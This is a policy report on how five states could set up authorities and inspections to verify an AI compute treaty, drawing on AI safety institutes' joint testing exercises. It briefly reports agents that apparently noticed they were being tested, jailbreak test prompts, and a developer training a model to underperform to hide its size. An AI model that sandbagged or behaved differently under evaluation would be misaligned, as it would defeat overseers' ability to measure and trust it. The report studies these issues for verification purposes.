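The director would have little independence from the ministry. The notice requires the director to take problems to a "competent authority", and MeitY officials help to run the Mission. Asianet Newsable's *IndiaAI Mission appoints Saurabh Vijay as CEO, Sudeep as COO* (2026) reports that Sudeep Shrivastava, who took over as chief operating officer in June, is a joint secretary at MeitY.

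The Mission also has a direct interest in computing. It has brought more than 38,000 AI chips into a subsidised national service and aims for 100,000, according to the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), an official summary. At the rate used earlier, 38,000 chips working together could reach the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 operations in about 15 hours. India's first declaration would therefore include its own government's programme, and the institute would have to check the Mission that hosts it.

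### What the guidelines leave to regulators

In December 2024 a member of parliament, Derek O'Brien, asked the government whether it saw the institute "as an advisor and not a regulator". The minister's reply described the Mission at length but did not answer the question. MeitY settled it on 5 November 2025 by releasing the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (Ravindran, Singh and colleagues, 2025), written by a committee under Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at IIT Madras.

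The guidelines make the institute responsible for research, risk assessment, testing AI systems, drafting standards and training. It also represents India in the international network of AI safety institutes. It can advise regulators and companies but has no power to give orders. The guidelines also suggest that it keep the government informed about companies' compliance, for which it would rely on information that companies publish or regulators share.

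Regulators for particular industries keep the enforcement powers. The Reserve Bank of India, for example, would deal with AI in finance. This works when a bank's model treats loan applicants unfairly, but a training run belongs to no industry until someone puts the model to use. If a developer trained a general-purpose model in Hyderabad and had not yet sold it, neither the banking nor the insurance regulator would have a reason to contact the developer.

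The committee wanted India to govern uses of AI and "not to regulate the underlying technology itself". A treaty on training compute would regulate that technology. The committee also advised regulators to avoid licences and mandatory approvals unless necessary, and proposed a database where companies could report AI incidents without fear of penalties.

Parts of the *India AI Governance Guidelines* could still help. The committee thought regulators needed to understand how data and computing power pass between companies, and suggested that companies share sensitive risk reports with regulators in confidence. It also expected some voluntary measures to become compulsory as the industry matured. MeitY could build on these ideas by trying out a declaration form with a few data centres that volunteer, although those that refuse would matter more.

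### Two new committees

The committee also proposed an inter-ministerial group to coordinate AI policy and a panel of experts to advise it. MeitY created both through orders dated 13 April 2026, *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* and *Constitution of Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)*. Vikaspedia's *India establishes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) for unified national strategy* confirms that the group, despite its longer name, implements the guidelines' recommendation.

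| | Proposed in November 2025 | Created in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chair of the group | Principal Scientific Adviser | Minister of electronics and IT |
| Home and foreign ministries | Members | Not listed |
| Regulators | Members | Not listed |
| National security officials | Experts on the advisory panel | One representative in the group |
| Economic officials | NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank | NITI Aayog, the chief economic adviser and the economic affairs department |

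The group can coordinate ministries, study gaps in the law and develop India's position on AI governance, but MeitY's order gives it no power over companies. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* calls it India's first top-level inter-ministerial body dedicated to coordinating AI policy. It would be a reasonable place to decide which ministry should lead on a treaty. But the changes in its membership make it less suited to that decision, because the foreign ministry would normally negotiate a treaty and the home ministry would have views on foreign inspectors.

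The group's chairman, Ashwini Vaishnaw, is also responsible for building up India's AI industry. The expert panel is at least as close to industry. Three of its six members represent trade bodies: NASSCOM for software, MAIT for hardware and the Data Security Council of India, which NASSCOM set up. The other three are MeitY's secretary and two IIT academics, one of them Ravindran. Trade bodies can usefully explain how data centres work, but they should not see individual companies' declarations.

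### What officials can demand now

The Information Technology Act of 2000 contains the powers closest to those a treaty authority would need, but Parliament wrote them to deal with hackers and online content.

| Section | What it allows | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| 69A | The government can order companies to block public access to online material | It could block a chatbot's website but not stop a training run |
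| 69B | An authorised agency can monitor and collect data about network traffic | Cyber security purposes only |
| 70B | CERT-In can demand information from data centres, companies and anyone else, and give them directions | Cyber security functions only, with no right of entry |
| 80 | Senior police and authorised officials can enter a public place to search for and arrest suspects | A private data centre is not a public place, and a routine inspection has no suspect |

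Section 70B goes furthest, because it expressly names data centres and CERT-In does not have to suspect them of anything. Anyone who ignores a demand can face up to a year in prison, a fine of up to ₹1 crore (roughly $110,000), or both. That fine is about five times the maximum under South Korea's AI law, but a frontier developer could easily pay it.

CERT-In used the section in April 2022 to issue standing directions. Companies have to report certain cyber incidents, including attacks on AI systems, within six hours and keep system logs for 180 days. Data centres and cloud companies must also record who their customers are, who owns those customers, and when and why they hired the service, and keep those records for at least five years.

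The customer records could be valuable under a treaty. If a foreign developer rents 10,000 chips near Mumbai through an Indian subsidiary, the data centre should have a record of who owns the subsidiary and why the subsidiary said it was renting them. Most published treaty designs would not require data centres to keep even these records.

But companies hand over these records only when CERT-In asks, so they are not declarations. The directions also do not require a count of chips or operations, and a customer could probably give "software development" as its purpose. The 180 days of logs might help an inspector reconstruct a recent training run, but a yearly declaration would also cover months for which the logs no longer existed.

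CERT-In could try to stretch its powers by directing large AI data centres to list their chips, arguing that it cannot protect valuable models from theft without knowing where they are. A court might accept that argument for a single inventory. A yearly requirement to report the compute used to train a model that nobody had attacked would be harder to defend, because the developer could object that the figure has nothing to do with cyber security.

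Section 69B resembles the network taps in some treaty designs, because whoever runs the equipment must help the agency reach the traffic data. Its purpose is again the obstacle, since it is meant for detecting intruders and malicious software, whereas a treaty authority would be watching the data centre's legitimate customers.

MeitY can also make rules under the Act quickly. It released new rules on AI-generated content on 10 February 2026 and brought them into force the same month, according to AZB & Partners' *India AI Regulatory Tracker* (2026). But these rules apply to online intermediaries, such as social media platforms, and deal with what users see. Rules must also stay within the scope of the Act, so the ministry could not use them to create a general duty to declare computing power.

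Existing law could therefore support incident reports, blocking orders and demands for customer records, but not regular declarations, except perhaps for a basic list of hardware.

### India's record on foreign inspectors

India has not stated a clear position on international inspection of AI. Its minister of state for external affairs, Kirti Vardhan Singh, spoke at a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva in July 2026. According to ANI's *India Calls for Human-Centric AI Governance at UN Dialogue* (2026), Singh called the UN the right place to agree on AI rules and asked for more help so that developing countries can take part in writing them. His reported remarks cover human oversight and human rights but do not address visits to data centres.

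In October, Vaishnaw seemed to favour a smaller group. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) reports that the minister urged the countries ranked in the world's top three or four for AI to agree on shared principles for evaluating it. MeitY had told the parliamentary committee that India ranked fourth. Vaishnaw's proposal is compatible with a role for the UN if the leading countries draft the rules and the UN adopts them, but it is unclear whether India would accept rules it had not helped to write.

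India's record on earlier treaties is better evidence of how it might respond to an AI treaty. India has never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five states keep nuclear weapons while inspectors check the others. Indian governments have long called it discriminatory. In 1996 India also refused to sign the treaty banning nuclear tests, which it considered unequal.

India accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention, which imposes the same bans on every member. It declared a stock of chemical weapons in 1997 and finished destroying it in 2009 under international verification. Its diplomats have also repeatedly asked for a binding verification protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors.

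India, then, has objected more to unequal rules than to inspection itself. It would likely resist an AI treaty that let the United States and China keep training models forbidden to everyone else, as it resisted the nuclear treaty. It would be much more likely to accept one that sent inspectors to the United States and China on the same terms as to India.

Even on equal terms, India might not allow full access. Under a 2009 agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency, it opened the reactors it had listed as civilian to inspection and kept its military ones closed. India could ask to draw up a similar list of civilian data centres. This would work less well than it does for reactors, because a developer can move a training run to an unlisted building in an afternoon, while a power station is hard to convert unnoticed. India might also want measurements and logs to stay in the country,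 as its chemical weapons law requires for samples.

### An executive order or an Act of Parliament

The case for moving quickly by executive order is stronger in India than in most countries. The cabinet can conclude a treaty without asking parliament first. India created its chemical weapons authority by resolution, years before it had a law in force. MeitY set up the AI group and the expert panel with short memoranda that its own minister approved.

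The government could also act through contracts. Companies supply computing to the Mission's subsidised service, so the Mission could pay them only if they report their chips, customers and large training runs and give inspectors access. This would need no new law, and India could usefully start by declaring the 38,000 chips already in the service.

These methods all depend on somebody's agreement. A private data centre that takes no public money could turn away an official who had only a government resolution. In *State of Madhya Pradesh v. Thakur Bharat Singh* (1967), India's Supreme Court held that the executive needs the authority of a law before it acts to anyone's disadvantage. Entering a company's premises against its will plainly requires such a law, as does fining it for a false declaration.

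The same court might also strike down a vague law. In 2004, in a case brought by Canara Bank, it struck down a state's provision that let people authorised by a local official enter premises and take documents. It objected that the provision did not limit who could be sent or require a reasonable basis for the search. A law for routine inspections, which are not based on suspicion, would have to specify who may enter, which sites they may choose and what they may copy.

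The critics of the executive route are therefore right that entry requires a law, but an ordinance could provide it instead of an Act. The president can issue an ordinance on the cabinet's advice when parliament is not sitting. It has the force of an Act from the day it is issued and lapses six weeks after parliament reassembles unless parliament approves it. An ordinance could give officials and foreign inspectors a right of entry within days. It would be a risky basis for a permanent system, since companies might delay until it expired.

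Article 253 of India's constitution lets Parliament pass laws for the whole country to implement a treaty, even on subjects that normally belong to the states. This would give it an advantage over Canada's Parliament, because it could create a register of data centres without having to frame it as criminal law.

India may pass a domestic AI law first. In December 2025 the government told parliament that it did not need a general AI law. Aryan (2026), in *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies*, reported that officials were already expecting a single legal framework for AI companies by the following April. In July MeitY's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, said that India might need dedicated legislation, according to Kumar (2026), in *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*.

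On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month (Hindustan Times, *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month*, 2026). Two months later the paper had not appeared, and the ministry cited developments in advanced AI models (Hindustan Times, *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed*, 2026).

The delay at least leaves time to widen the plan. The officials who spoke to Aryan described rules for companies that operate or offer AI services in India. A company that rents chips to a developer with no Indian customers might fall outside these rules, as under Japan's bill. The paper could propose requiring every large computing site to report its chips and customers, building on the records that CERT-In already requires.

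It could also propose a body to receive those reports. MeitY is the obvious candidate, but it would be inspecting chips that it subsidises. An office under the Cabinet Secretariat, where India put its chemical weapons authority, would be further from the industry and closer to the security agencies. CERT-In and the Telecommunication Engineering Center could supply engineers from the start. The IndiaAI Safety Institute could join them as a technical agent for model tests once it has a director, a permanent team and enough funding to support them.

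## What the institutes have tested so far, and with whose permission

In all five states, the AI institute looks better suited to be a technical agent than a national authority. How well it would fill that role depends on what its staff can do, and the best public evidence of this is the three joint testing exercises the institutes have published since 2024. All three examined how AI models behave, and none involved counting chips or checking the records of a training run.

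### The network and its members

The institutes cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Members renamed it at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and Britain became coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

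The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Members met in India in February 2026, and under India's AI guidelines its institute is expected to take part, but India had still not joined when Britain published the list in July.

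The new name reflects a narrower purpose of improving the science of testing AI. By July 2026 the members had finished their first guidance for outside testers, on topics such as choosing benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and keeping logs. The American member expects to use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests", according to its parent agency, NIST (2026). The network is therefore a place to agree on methods, and membership doesn't give an institute the right to test a company's model or enter its buildings.

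### November 2024: one model, three scores

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first exercise, a pilot. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that they tested Llama-3.1 405B, a model anyone can download, on three public benchmarks covering school mathematics, reading comprehension and knowledge in 14 languages. Two of the benchmarks were already too easy for leading models, but the teams mainly wanted to know whether different governments would get the same result from the same model.

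At first, Singapore AISI scored the model at 89.9 per cent in mathematics and the American institute scored it at 96.4 per cent, although both had shown it the same eight worked examples. The teams shared their code and logs, read the model's answers together, and traced the gap to limits on answer length and to how their software picked out the final answer. After corrections, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2 per cent.

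The reading scores differed because the teams set up the test differently. The American team wrote detailed instructions and had the model reason step by step, and the model scored 82.7 out of 100. With basic instructions, it scored 77.5 in Singapore and 73.3 in Britain. If a treaty had set a limit at 80, the same model would have exceeded it only in the American test. A treaty that used such tests would have to specify the instructions as well as the questions.

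### February 2025: ten languages

Singapore AISI also led the second exercise. J-AISI co-led the language tests, and Britain led a separate part on cyber security. The language tests used Mistral Large and Gemma 2, which are also free to download. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes 699 English prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. The institutes translated these into nine other languages, producing more than 6,000 new prompts.

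Singapore AISI ran the tests in all ten languages, and Japan and Australia repeated them in Japanese and Mandarin. A third AI model evaluated every answer, and people at the institutes checked its evaluations. On average, the human reviewers accepted 85.1 per cent of one model's answers and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Jailbreaks were the weakest area, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one of the models gave acceptable answers to only about half of them.

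The AI judge was unreliable in several languages. It disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9 per cent of answers in Japanese and 15 per cent in Telugu. The disagreements often involved answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help anyway. One prompt, for example, asked about running a DNA test on a named person's hair. The judge accepted the answer because it was factual and included a warning, but the human reviewer rejected it because it still explained how to go ahead.

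Most results came from a single run, and most languages had few reviewers. The Canadian team translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and some prompts about malicious uses no longer made sense. A treaty test would need a rule on whose law to use in deciding what counts as harmful.

### July 2025: AI agents

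The third exercise covered AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. Singapore AISI led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on cyberattacks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of two models in nine languages, with 156 tasks in each language. One model had closed weights, so the testers could not download it. In one task, an agent had to post tweets from a file, and one of the tweets contained a password. The agent passed if it left the password out or asked what to do.

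The two models passed about 46 per cent and 23 per cent of tasks on average. Not all the failures were dangerous, because in some tasks an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or could not use its tools. In English, agents made execution errors in about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks. The samples were also small, and with 156 tasks, a pass rate of 46 per cent has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way.

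Translation caused some of the failures, for example when a translator changed a name in the task but not in the tool, and the tool stopped working. Some agents also appeared to notice that they were in a simulation, at least seven times in English alone. An agent that recognises a test may behave differently in real use.

AI judges did worse than in the second exercise. One disagreed with people on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The first two are Indian languages, but no Indian institute took part. Until the judges improve, people will have to read most of the results, which in this exercise meant about 2,800 records of an agent's actions.

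Britain, Australia and the EU tested two open models on two sets of hacking exercises. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*, faults in the test computers affected 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks that the models failed. The scores may therefore have understated the models' abilities, which would be a dangerous error in a treaty test.

### What each institute did

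*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses the published accounts to identify which institutes designed the tests, which ran the models and which only translated or checked answers. It finds no joint exercise after July 2025.

| Institute | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore AISI | Co-led and ran tests | Led and ran tests | Co-led and ran tests |
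| J-AISI | No recorded role | Co-led and ran tests in Japanese | Translated and checked answers |
| Korea AISI | No recorded role | Translated and checked answers | Ran its own variations |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | No recorded role | Translated and checked answers | Translated, checked answers and analysed cyber logs |
| IndiaAI Safety Institute | Did not exist | No role | No role |

On this record, Singapore AISI is the most experienced of the five at testing models. It has also run smaller tests with three of the others. For instance, Singapore AISI and Korea AISI gave agents 12 routine office tasks, such as onboarding a new employee, and looked for five kinds of data leak (Singapore AI Safety Institute (2026)). Singapore AISI also worked with the Canadian AI Safety Institute to study whether AI judges are consistent across languages.

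In July 2025, Korea AISI ran one model five times at each of 11 randomness settings and found no significant difference in safety. It also compared six other models of different sizes.

Adan and colleagues found no record of Canada's institute running a model in any exercise, and they could not tell whether it had chosen this limited role or lacked the means for a larger one. The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) ran models in 2025, but its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) still lists in-house evaluation as a future aim.

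The testers also replaced the models' names with letters in the published results, even for the two open models of February 2025. That is reasonable in a study of methods, but a national authority would have to say which company's model had failed.

### Public models, early access and legal access

Except for the closed models in the July 2025 exercise, the institutes used models they could download and run on their own computers. This is the most independent kind of access because nobody can withdraw it. But it comes only after the developer has released the model, and it never covers models that companies keep for their own use.

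Some developers let institutes test models before release. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes the American institute's 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which provided for access to major new models before and after release. Early access lets testers find faults that the developer can fix before release, but the developer decides which version they test and for how long, and can end access at any time.

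The third kind is access compelled by law, which none of the five institutes has. Other bodies, such as South Korea's science ministry, hold the powers closest to it.

| Institute | Known agreement with a developer | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| J-AISI | Anthropic, October 2025 | Exchange of information on evaluation methods; access to unreleased models unconfirmed |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Cohere | Joint research; access to unreleased models unconfirmed |
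| Korea AISI | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Singapore AISI | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| IndiaAI Safety Institute | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

The Japan AI Safety Institute and Anthropic describe their agreement differently. The institute's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました。* (2025) summarises it as an exchange of information and good practice on how companies evaluate their models, and does not mention access to the models. When Anthropic announced a similar agreement with Australia, it wrote that its arrangements with the American, British and Japanese institutes had included early access and information sharing.

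Anthropic's sentence covers three institutes together, so it is weak evidence that J-AISI receives unreleased models. In its March 2026 report, J-AISI says that Japan still needs to explore cooperation with companies on safety assessments, which suggests that such tests are not yet routine.

Japan's government secured a promise of early access to one model, Claude Mythos, in May 2026. According to Nation Thailand's *Japan to receive early access to Claude Mythos AI model from Anthropic*, the minister Satsuki Katayama said the government and Japanese companies would get the model within two weeks to help them prepare for cyberattacks. Katayama had learned of the plan from Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary. The American government was clearly involved in the decision, but it is unconfirmed whether J-AISI was among the users.

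### Britain's 17 days without assured access

Britain's AI Security Institute has several times as many staff as J-AISI and much more experience of testing unreleased models. According to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), this testing has found dozens of vulnerabilities. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the BBC in October 2026 that Britain was the best in the world at such testing. But the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model, so it depends on developers' goodwill.

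In late September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the reason given as "Because they're American companies". The White House also wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

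The companies did not object, and Anthropic limited the institute's access to its new model, Claude Mythos 5.1, according to *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant that cites Politico. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) notes that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute.

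On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) described the reversal as a sign of a softer line on international safety work. The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute would keep its early access. Narayan said Britain had been "working closely with the U.S. government" to retain it, and that the institute had also received Google's unreleased Gemini 4 Argon (Japan Today's *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models*).

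Narayan's reply was good news for the institute, but it also showed that access depends on Washington as well as on the companies. The five smaller institutes have less to offer in return and would probably find it harder to regain access. A 17-day gap would also be long under a treaty, because at the rate used earlier, a data centre with 10,000 chips could complete seven training runs of 10^24 operations in that time.

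A British law would have solved only part of the problem. If Washington had forbidden the companies to share their models, rather than asking them not to, a company with its model on American servers would have had to break either British or American law. A treaty that included the United States could prevent that conflict by requiring Washington to permit the tests.

### What a model test cannot reveal

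Even with guaranteed access to every model, the institutes could not do most of a treaty's work through testing. A test score, like an AI Verify report, does not show how much compute a developer used to train a model. Two models with the same score may have needed very different amounts, because one developer had better data or methods, or trained its model on a larger model's answers.

In Korea AISI's comparison of model sizes, larger models usually behaved more safely than smaller versions of the same model, but in one pair the larger model did worse on the fraud tasks. Nobody could have told from those scores which of the two was larger. Ability scores would probably follow size more closely than safety scores, but they would still give only a rough estimate, and a developer that wanted to hide a large training run could train the model to underperform.

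An institute also cannot test a model it doesn't know about, such as one that a company trains in an undeclared data centre and never releases.

To check declarations, a technical agent would need people who can:

- audit a chip inventory, by matching the serial numbers in the racks against purchase, import and repair records and finding out what happened to any missing chips
- check computing records, by comparing job schedules with power readings and network traffic
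- inspect the monitoring equipment for signs that somebody has altered or bypassed it
- look for undeclared sites
- preserve evidence so that a court or an international inspectorate can rely on it.

The published tests provide no evidence that any of the five institutes can do these things. Some employees may have the skills from earlier jobs, but more people with those skills probably work for data-centre operators, customs services, electricity companies and police computer units. An institute that recruits mainly AI researchers will not find them.

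Britain also has a gap in verification. Cavanaugh and Camilleri list it among several important fields that remain underdeveloped, and suggest that the British institute could draw up a research programme for it.

Some of the testing experience would still be useful. The three teams traced a gap of more than six percentage points to their own software, and a national authority and foreign inspectors would have to trace disagreements between their figures in the same way. Korean and Canadian staff have analysed long logs of agents' actions, which is at least related to reading the logs of a training run. The network could build on this by having several institutes separately audit the same government-owned data centre and compare their counts.

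### Whether inspection would cost companies' trust

Developers share unreleased models partly because they expect useful findings at little risk. If the institute testing those models could also report them for a breach, their lawyers would want to approve every answer, and engineers might stop volunteering problems. The institute would then know less about the most dangerous models than before it gained any powers. British officials already have to be careful about this. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the UK institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow.

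A legal duty makes trust less necessary. If the law requires a company to declare its chips, refusing is an offence, whether or not the company likes the people who check them. In September, years of good relations did not stop the companies from complying with the White House's request, which also weakens the case for relying on trust. Anthropic's evidence to Japan's working group showed that not every developer is hostile to binding rules.

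Each side is right about a different part of the job. Inspectors need little goodwill from a company to count chips or measure power use, because they can see the racks and read the meter themselves. Model testing requires more goodwill, because testers often need a version without the usual safeguards and help from engineers who know where the model behaves strangely. Even a law that forces a company to hand over the model can hardly force those engineers to be forthcoming.

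A state could therefore keep the institute as a technical agent that continues its voluntary tests and lends specialists to the national authority when asked. A separate inspection team would waste little expertise, since the institutes would have to hire different people for inspections anyway. Japan's NITE already does both expert assessment and inspections, but chemical companies must deal with it.

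A voluntary test would be hard to handle if it uncovered a breach, such as when a developer shares a model with the institute along with papers showing that its training exceeded the treaty's limit. Developers would share less if the institute had to report everything, but if it could report nothing, a company could protect itself by confessing to the institute before inspectors arrived. A workable rule would keep ordinary faults confidential but require the institute to report any sign of a banned training run or an undeclared site. Companies would have to know this rule before they shared anything.

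## From naming an authority to the first inspection: the steps, and which state could start first

Of the five states, Singapore could probably receive international inspectors first, about 11 to 19 months after signing an AI treaty. Japan and South Korea would need a few months more, and India and Canada would need one and a half to three and a half years. These rough estimates assume that each government works on several tasks at once. It has to choose a legal form for its authority, bring the treaty into domestic law and name the authority. It then has to find the companies, collect their declarations, agree inspection rules for each site, train escorts and hold a trial inspection.

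### Choosing the legal form

| Legal form | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The AI institute itself | Experts already in post | No powers, and research partners may stop sharing |
| A ministry or regulator, with the institute as technical agent | Existing staff, budget and some powers | A body that promotes AI decides what to report |
| A new statutory body | Independence and secrecy rules designed for the job | Slow start and no experience |

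Making the institute the authority would save little time, even though it already has experts. A law can only give duties to a body that can legally hold them, and none of the five institutes is known to be a legal entity in its own right. Parliament would first have to turn the institute into a separate statutory body, which is much the same work as creating a new one.

A new body can have a head with a fixed term, its own budget and strict secrecy rules from the first day. But it has to find offices, appoint its leaders and write its procedures before it can start work. Canada's government expects its planned digital commission to need 12 to 18 months or more, which is a fair guide to how long this takes.

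For a treaty that takes effect within two years, a ministry or regulator is the better choice because it can start sooner. Parliament can reduce the conflict of interest by putting the treaty staff in a separate unit and making it an offence for anyone outside the unit to change its findings. It could also set a date, perhaps five years later, by which the unit must become an independent body unless parliament votes otherwise.

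This step is going wrong if ministries are arguing over who will lead before anyone has listed the powers the leader will need. Another bad sign is a draft law that gives the authority many functions but, like Japan's AI law, only asks companies to cooperate.

### How a treaty takes effect in each state

Without a new law, a government can name a contact point, declare the chips it owns and take inspectors to sites whose owners agree. It needs a statute to make a private company report, admit inspectors against its will or pay a fine. All five states would need such a statute under an AI treaty with inspections, although they would pass it in different ways.

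South Korea gives treaties the most direct effect. Under Article 6 of the *Constitution of the Republic of Korea* (Korea Legislation Research Institute), a properly concluded and promulgated treaty has the same effect as domestic law. An AI treaty would therefore bind South Korea, but officials could hardly apply it if it required the country to collect declarations without specifying which ministry collects them, on what form, or how much a company is fined for a false one.

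According to *Treaty Making by the ROK*, from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the legislation ministry reviews a treaty's text, the State Council (the cabinet) discusses it and the president approves it. Article 60 of the constitution then requires the National Assembly's consent for certain treaties, including those that restrict sovereignty, impose an important financial burden or concern legislative matters. A treaty that admits foreign inspectors would probably need consent on more than one of these grounds.

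Asia Economy reported in 2021 that the government decides whether a treaty needs the Assembly's consent, and that the Assembly can accept or reject a concluded treaty but not amend it. In 2016 the government refused opposition requests for a vote on deploying THAAD, an American missile defence system. Avoiding a vote on an AI treaty might save a few months, but it would be a poor way to start, because the same Assembly would have to pass the law on declarations and fines.

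A treaty needs a vote in the Diet, Japan's parliament, if it requires Japan to pass a new law, amend an existing one or keep one in place, according to Japan's official questionnaire reply in the Council of Europe's *Treaties not requiring parliamentary approval* (2026). An AI treaty would therefore go to the Diet even if the planned AI bill had already supplied every power the treaty required, because Japan would be promising to keep that law in place.

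Japan's cabinet cannot fill gaps in the law by itself, because its orders may include penalties only if a law authorises them. Japan can apply a treaty provisionally before it takes effect if the treaty allows this, but only within existing laws and budgets. Officials could then declare government computers early, but could not force a private data centre to report.

Singapore's government concludes treaties alone. According to Singapore Law Watch's *Ch. 05 Singapore and International Law*, the courts have held that a treaty creates no domestic duties or powers until legislation puts it into effect. Parliament could in principle refuse to pass that legislation even if the treaty required it, which would leave Singapore in breach.

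Singapore can start drafting early, because lawyers from the Attorney-General's Chambers often take part in treaty negotiations and can advise during the talks on whether a law is needed (NUS Centre for International Law, 2016). Some Singaporean acts simply give a treaty's text the force of law. That worked for a UN convention on the sale of goods, but an inspection treaty would also need local offences and a named authority.

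Singapore has a faster route for decisions of the UN Security Council. It passed its United Nations Act after the attacks of September 2001 so that the government could quickly set new legal standards when the Council required them (Lim 2002, *Executive Lawmaking in Compliance of International Treaty*). If the Council ordered every state to declare its AI chips, ministers might be able to use that Act, but an ordinary treaty would not trigger it.

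Canada's government also concludes treaties without a vote in parliament, but it promises to get the law ready first. According to its reply to the same Council of Europe questionnaire, the government signs the treaty, tables it in parliament for 21 sitting days, then introduces any implementing bill, and ratifies only once parliament has passed the bill. If part of the treaty falls under provincial powers, the provinces must have their own laws in place before the treaty takes effect for Canada.

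This sequence should prevent what happened in India, which belonged to the chemical weapons treaty for years before it had a law to implement it. But an act can pass in time for ratification and still not take effect for years, as happened with Canada's chemical weapons law. The Library of Parliament describes a stricter test, under which ratification must wait until measures are in place to implement the agreement in Canadian law. For an AI treaty, those measures should include the commencement order and the regulations.

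The 21-day waiting period is also government policy rather than law. In October 2025 an opposition MP supported a bill to make it compulsory, complaining that the government had not kept to it (debate record, openparliament.ca, 2025).

In Indian practice, parliament does not vote on the treaty itself (Shanthakumar, 2018, *Process for Ratification of Treaties in India*), but only domestic law binds companies. In a tax case involving Nestlé, the Supreme Court held that a ratified treaty is not enforceable by itself and that only parliament can legislate on it, according to a summary by the accounting firm KPMG. The cabinet could therefore make India a member within weeks but leave its national authority with no law to enforce.

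In any of the five countries, the clearest warning sign is that the government is preparing to ratify the treaty but the implementing act has no date to take effect. This delay is hard to see from abroad because the act has already been passed.

### Naming the authority and finding the companies

The OPCW's model decree for naming a national authority opens by referring to two earlier laws, one approving ratification and one on implementation. Naming the authority by decree lets a government move the job later without returning to parliament, while naming it in the statute protects it from a minister who dislikes its findings. A good compromise would be to fix the powers and the unit's independence in the statute and leave the choice of ministry to a decree.

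The named authority needs a duty officer from its first day. Other states could easily test this by having the inspectorate send a practice notice at the weekend. If nobody acknowledges it within an hour, the government has not yet staffed the office.

To find the companies, the authority can require everyone with AI chips to register, or it can build its own list of large sites and write to their owners. Registration makes the companies do the work and finds sites officials would not think of. But without a minimum size for registration, it could stall as India's chemical weapons register did. Building a list works well for large data centres because they need big electricity connections. Officials could start with the grid companies' records, then add customs data and the names of cloud customers.

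Suppose the grid companies report 50 connections large enough for a 10-megawatt data centre, and the authority's register lists 38 of them. Some of the other 12 may serve factories, but somebody has to visit or phone each site to check. If the register lists only companies that came forward, and nobody can account for the remaining connections, the authority has not finished this step.

### Collecting the first declarations

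The authority can ask companies to declare everything at once or in stages. A staged declaration might cover buildings, owners, power supply and chip numbers in the first month, and training runs a few months later. Companies can answer the first set of questions from purchase records, but reconstructing past training runs may involve several businesses in different countries. With staging, however, a company could finish a banned run before it had to report it. If the treaty sets a 30-day deadline, it may be best to let companies report past training runs later but require them to report current and planned ones immediately.

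The next task is to check the declarations, and India's chemical weapons law gives a useful standard for this. Its statement of purpose, as reproduced by Indian Kanoon, makes the authority responsible for checking that declarations are accurate, consistent and complete. Suppose 50 sites have to answer by the fifteenth day of a 30-day period. The authority then has about ten working days to check the answers, so with ten checkers, each site would get an average of two days of one checker's time. That is enough to compare chip numbers with power use and make a few telephone calls, but not to visit the site.

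If the authority forwards 50 declarations without querying any, it has almost certainly missed mistakes. Round numbers are also suspect, since a company that reports exactly 10,000 chips may have copied the figure from a sales brochure.

### Agreeing site rules and training escorts

Each site needs a facility agreement like those under the chemical weapons treaty, with added rules on who connects any measuring equipment and where the inspectors' notes are kept overnight. The authority could negotiate every agreement separately, which would suit unusual buildings but could take years. A standard agreement with a short annex for each site would be faster and make it harder for one company to win special treatment.

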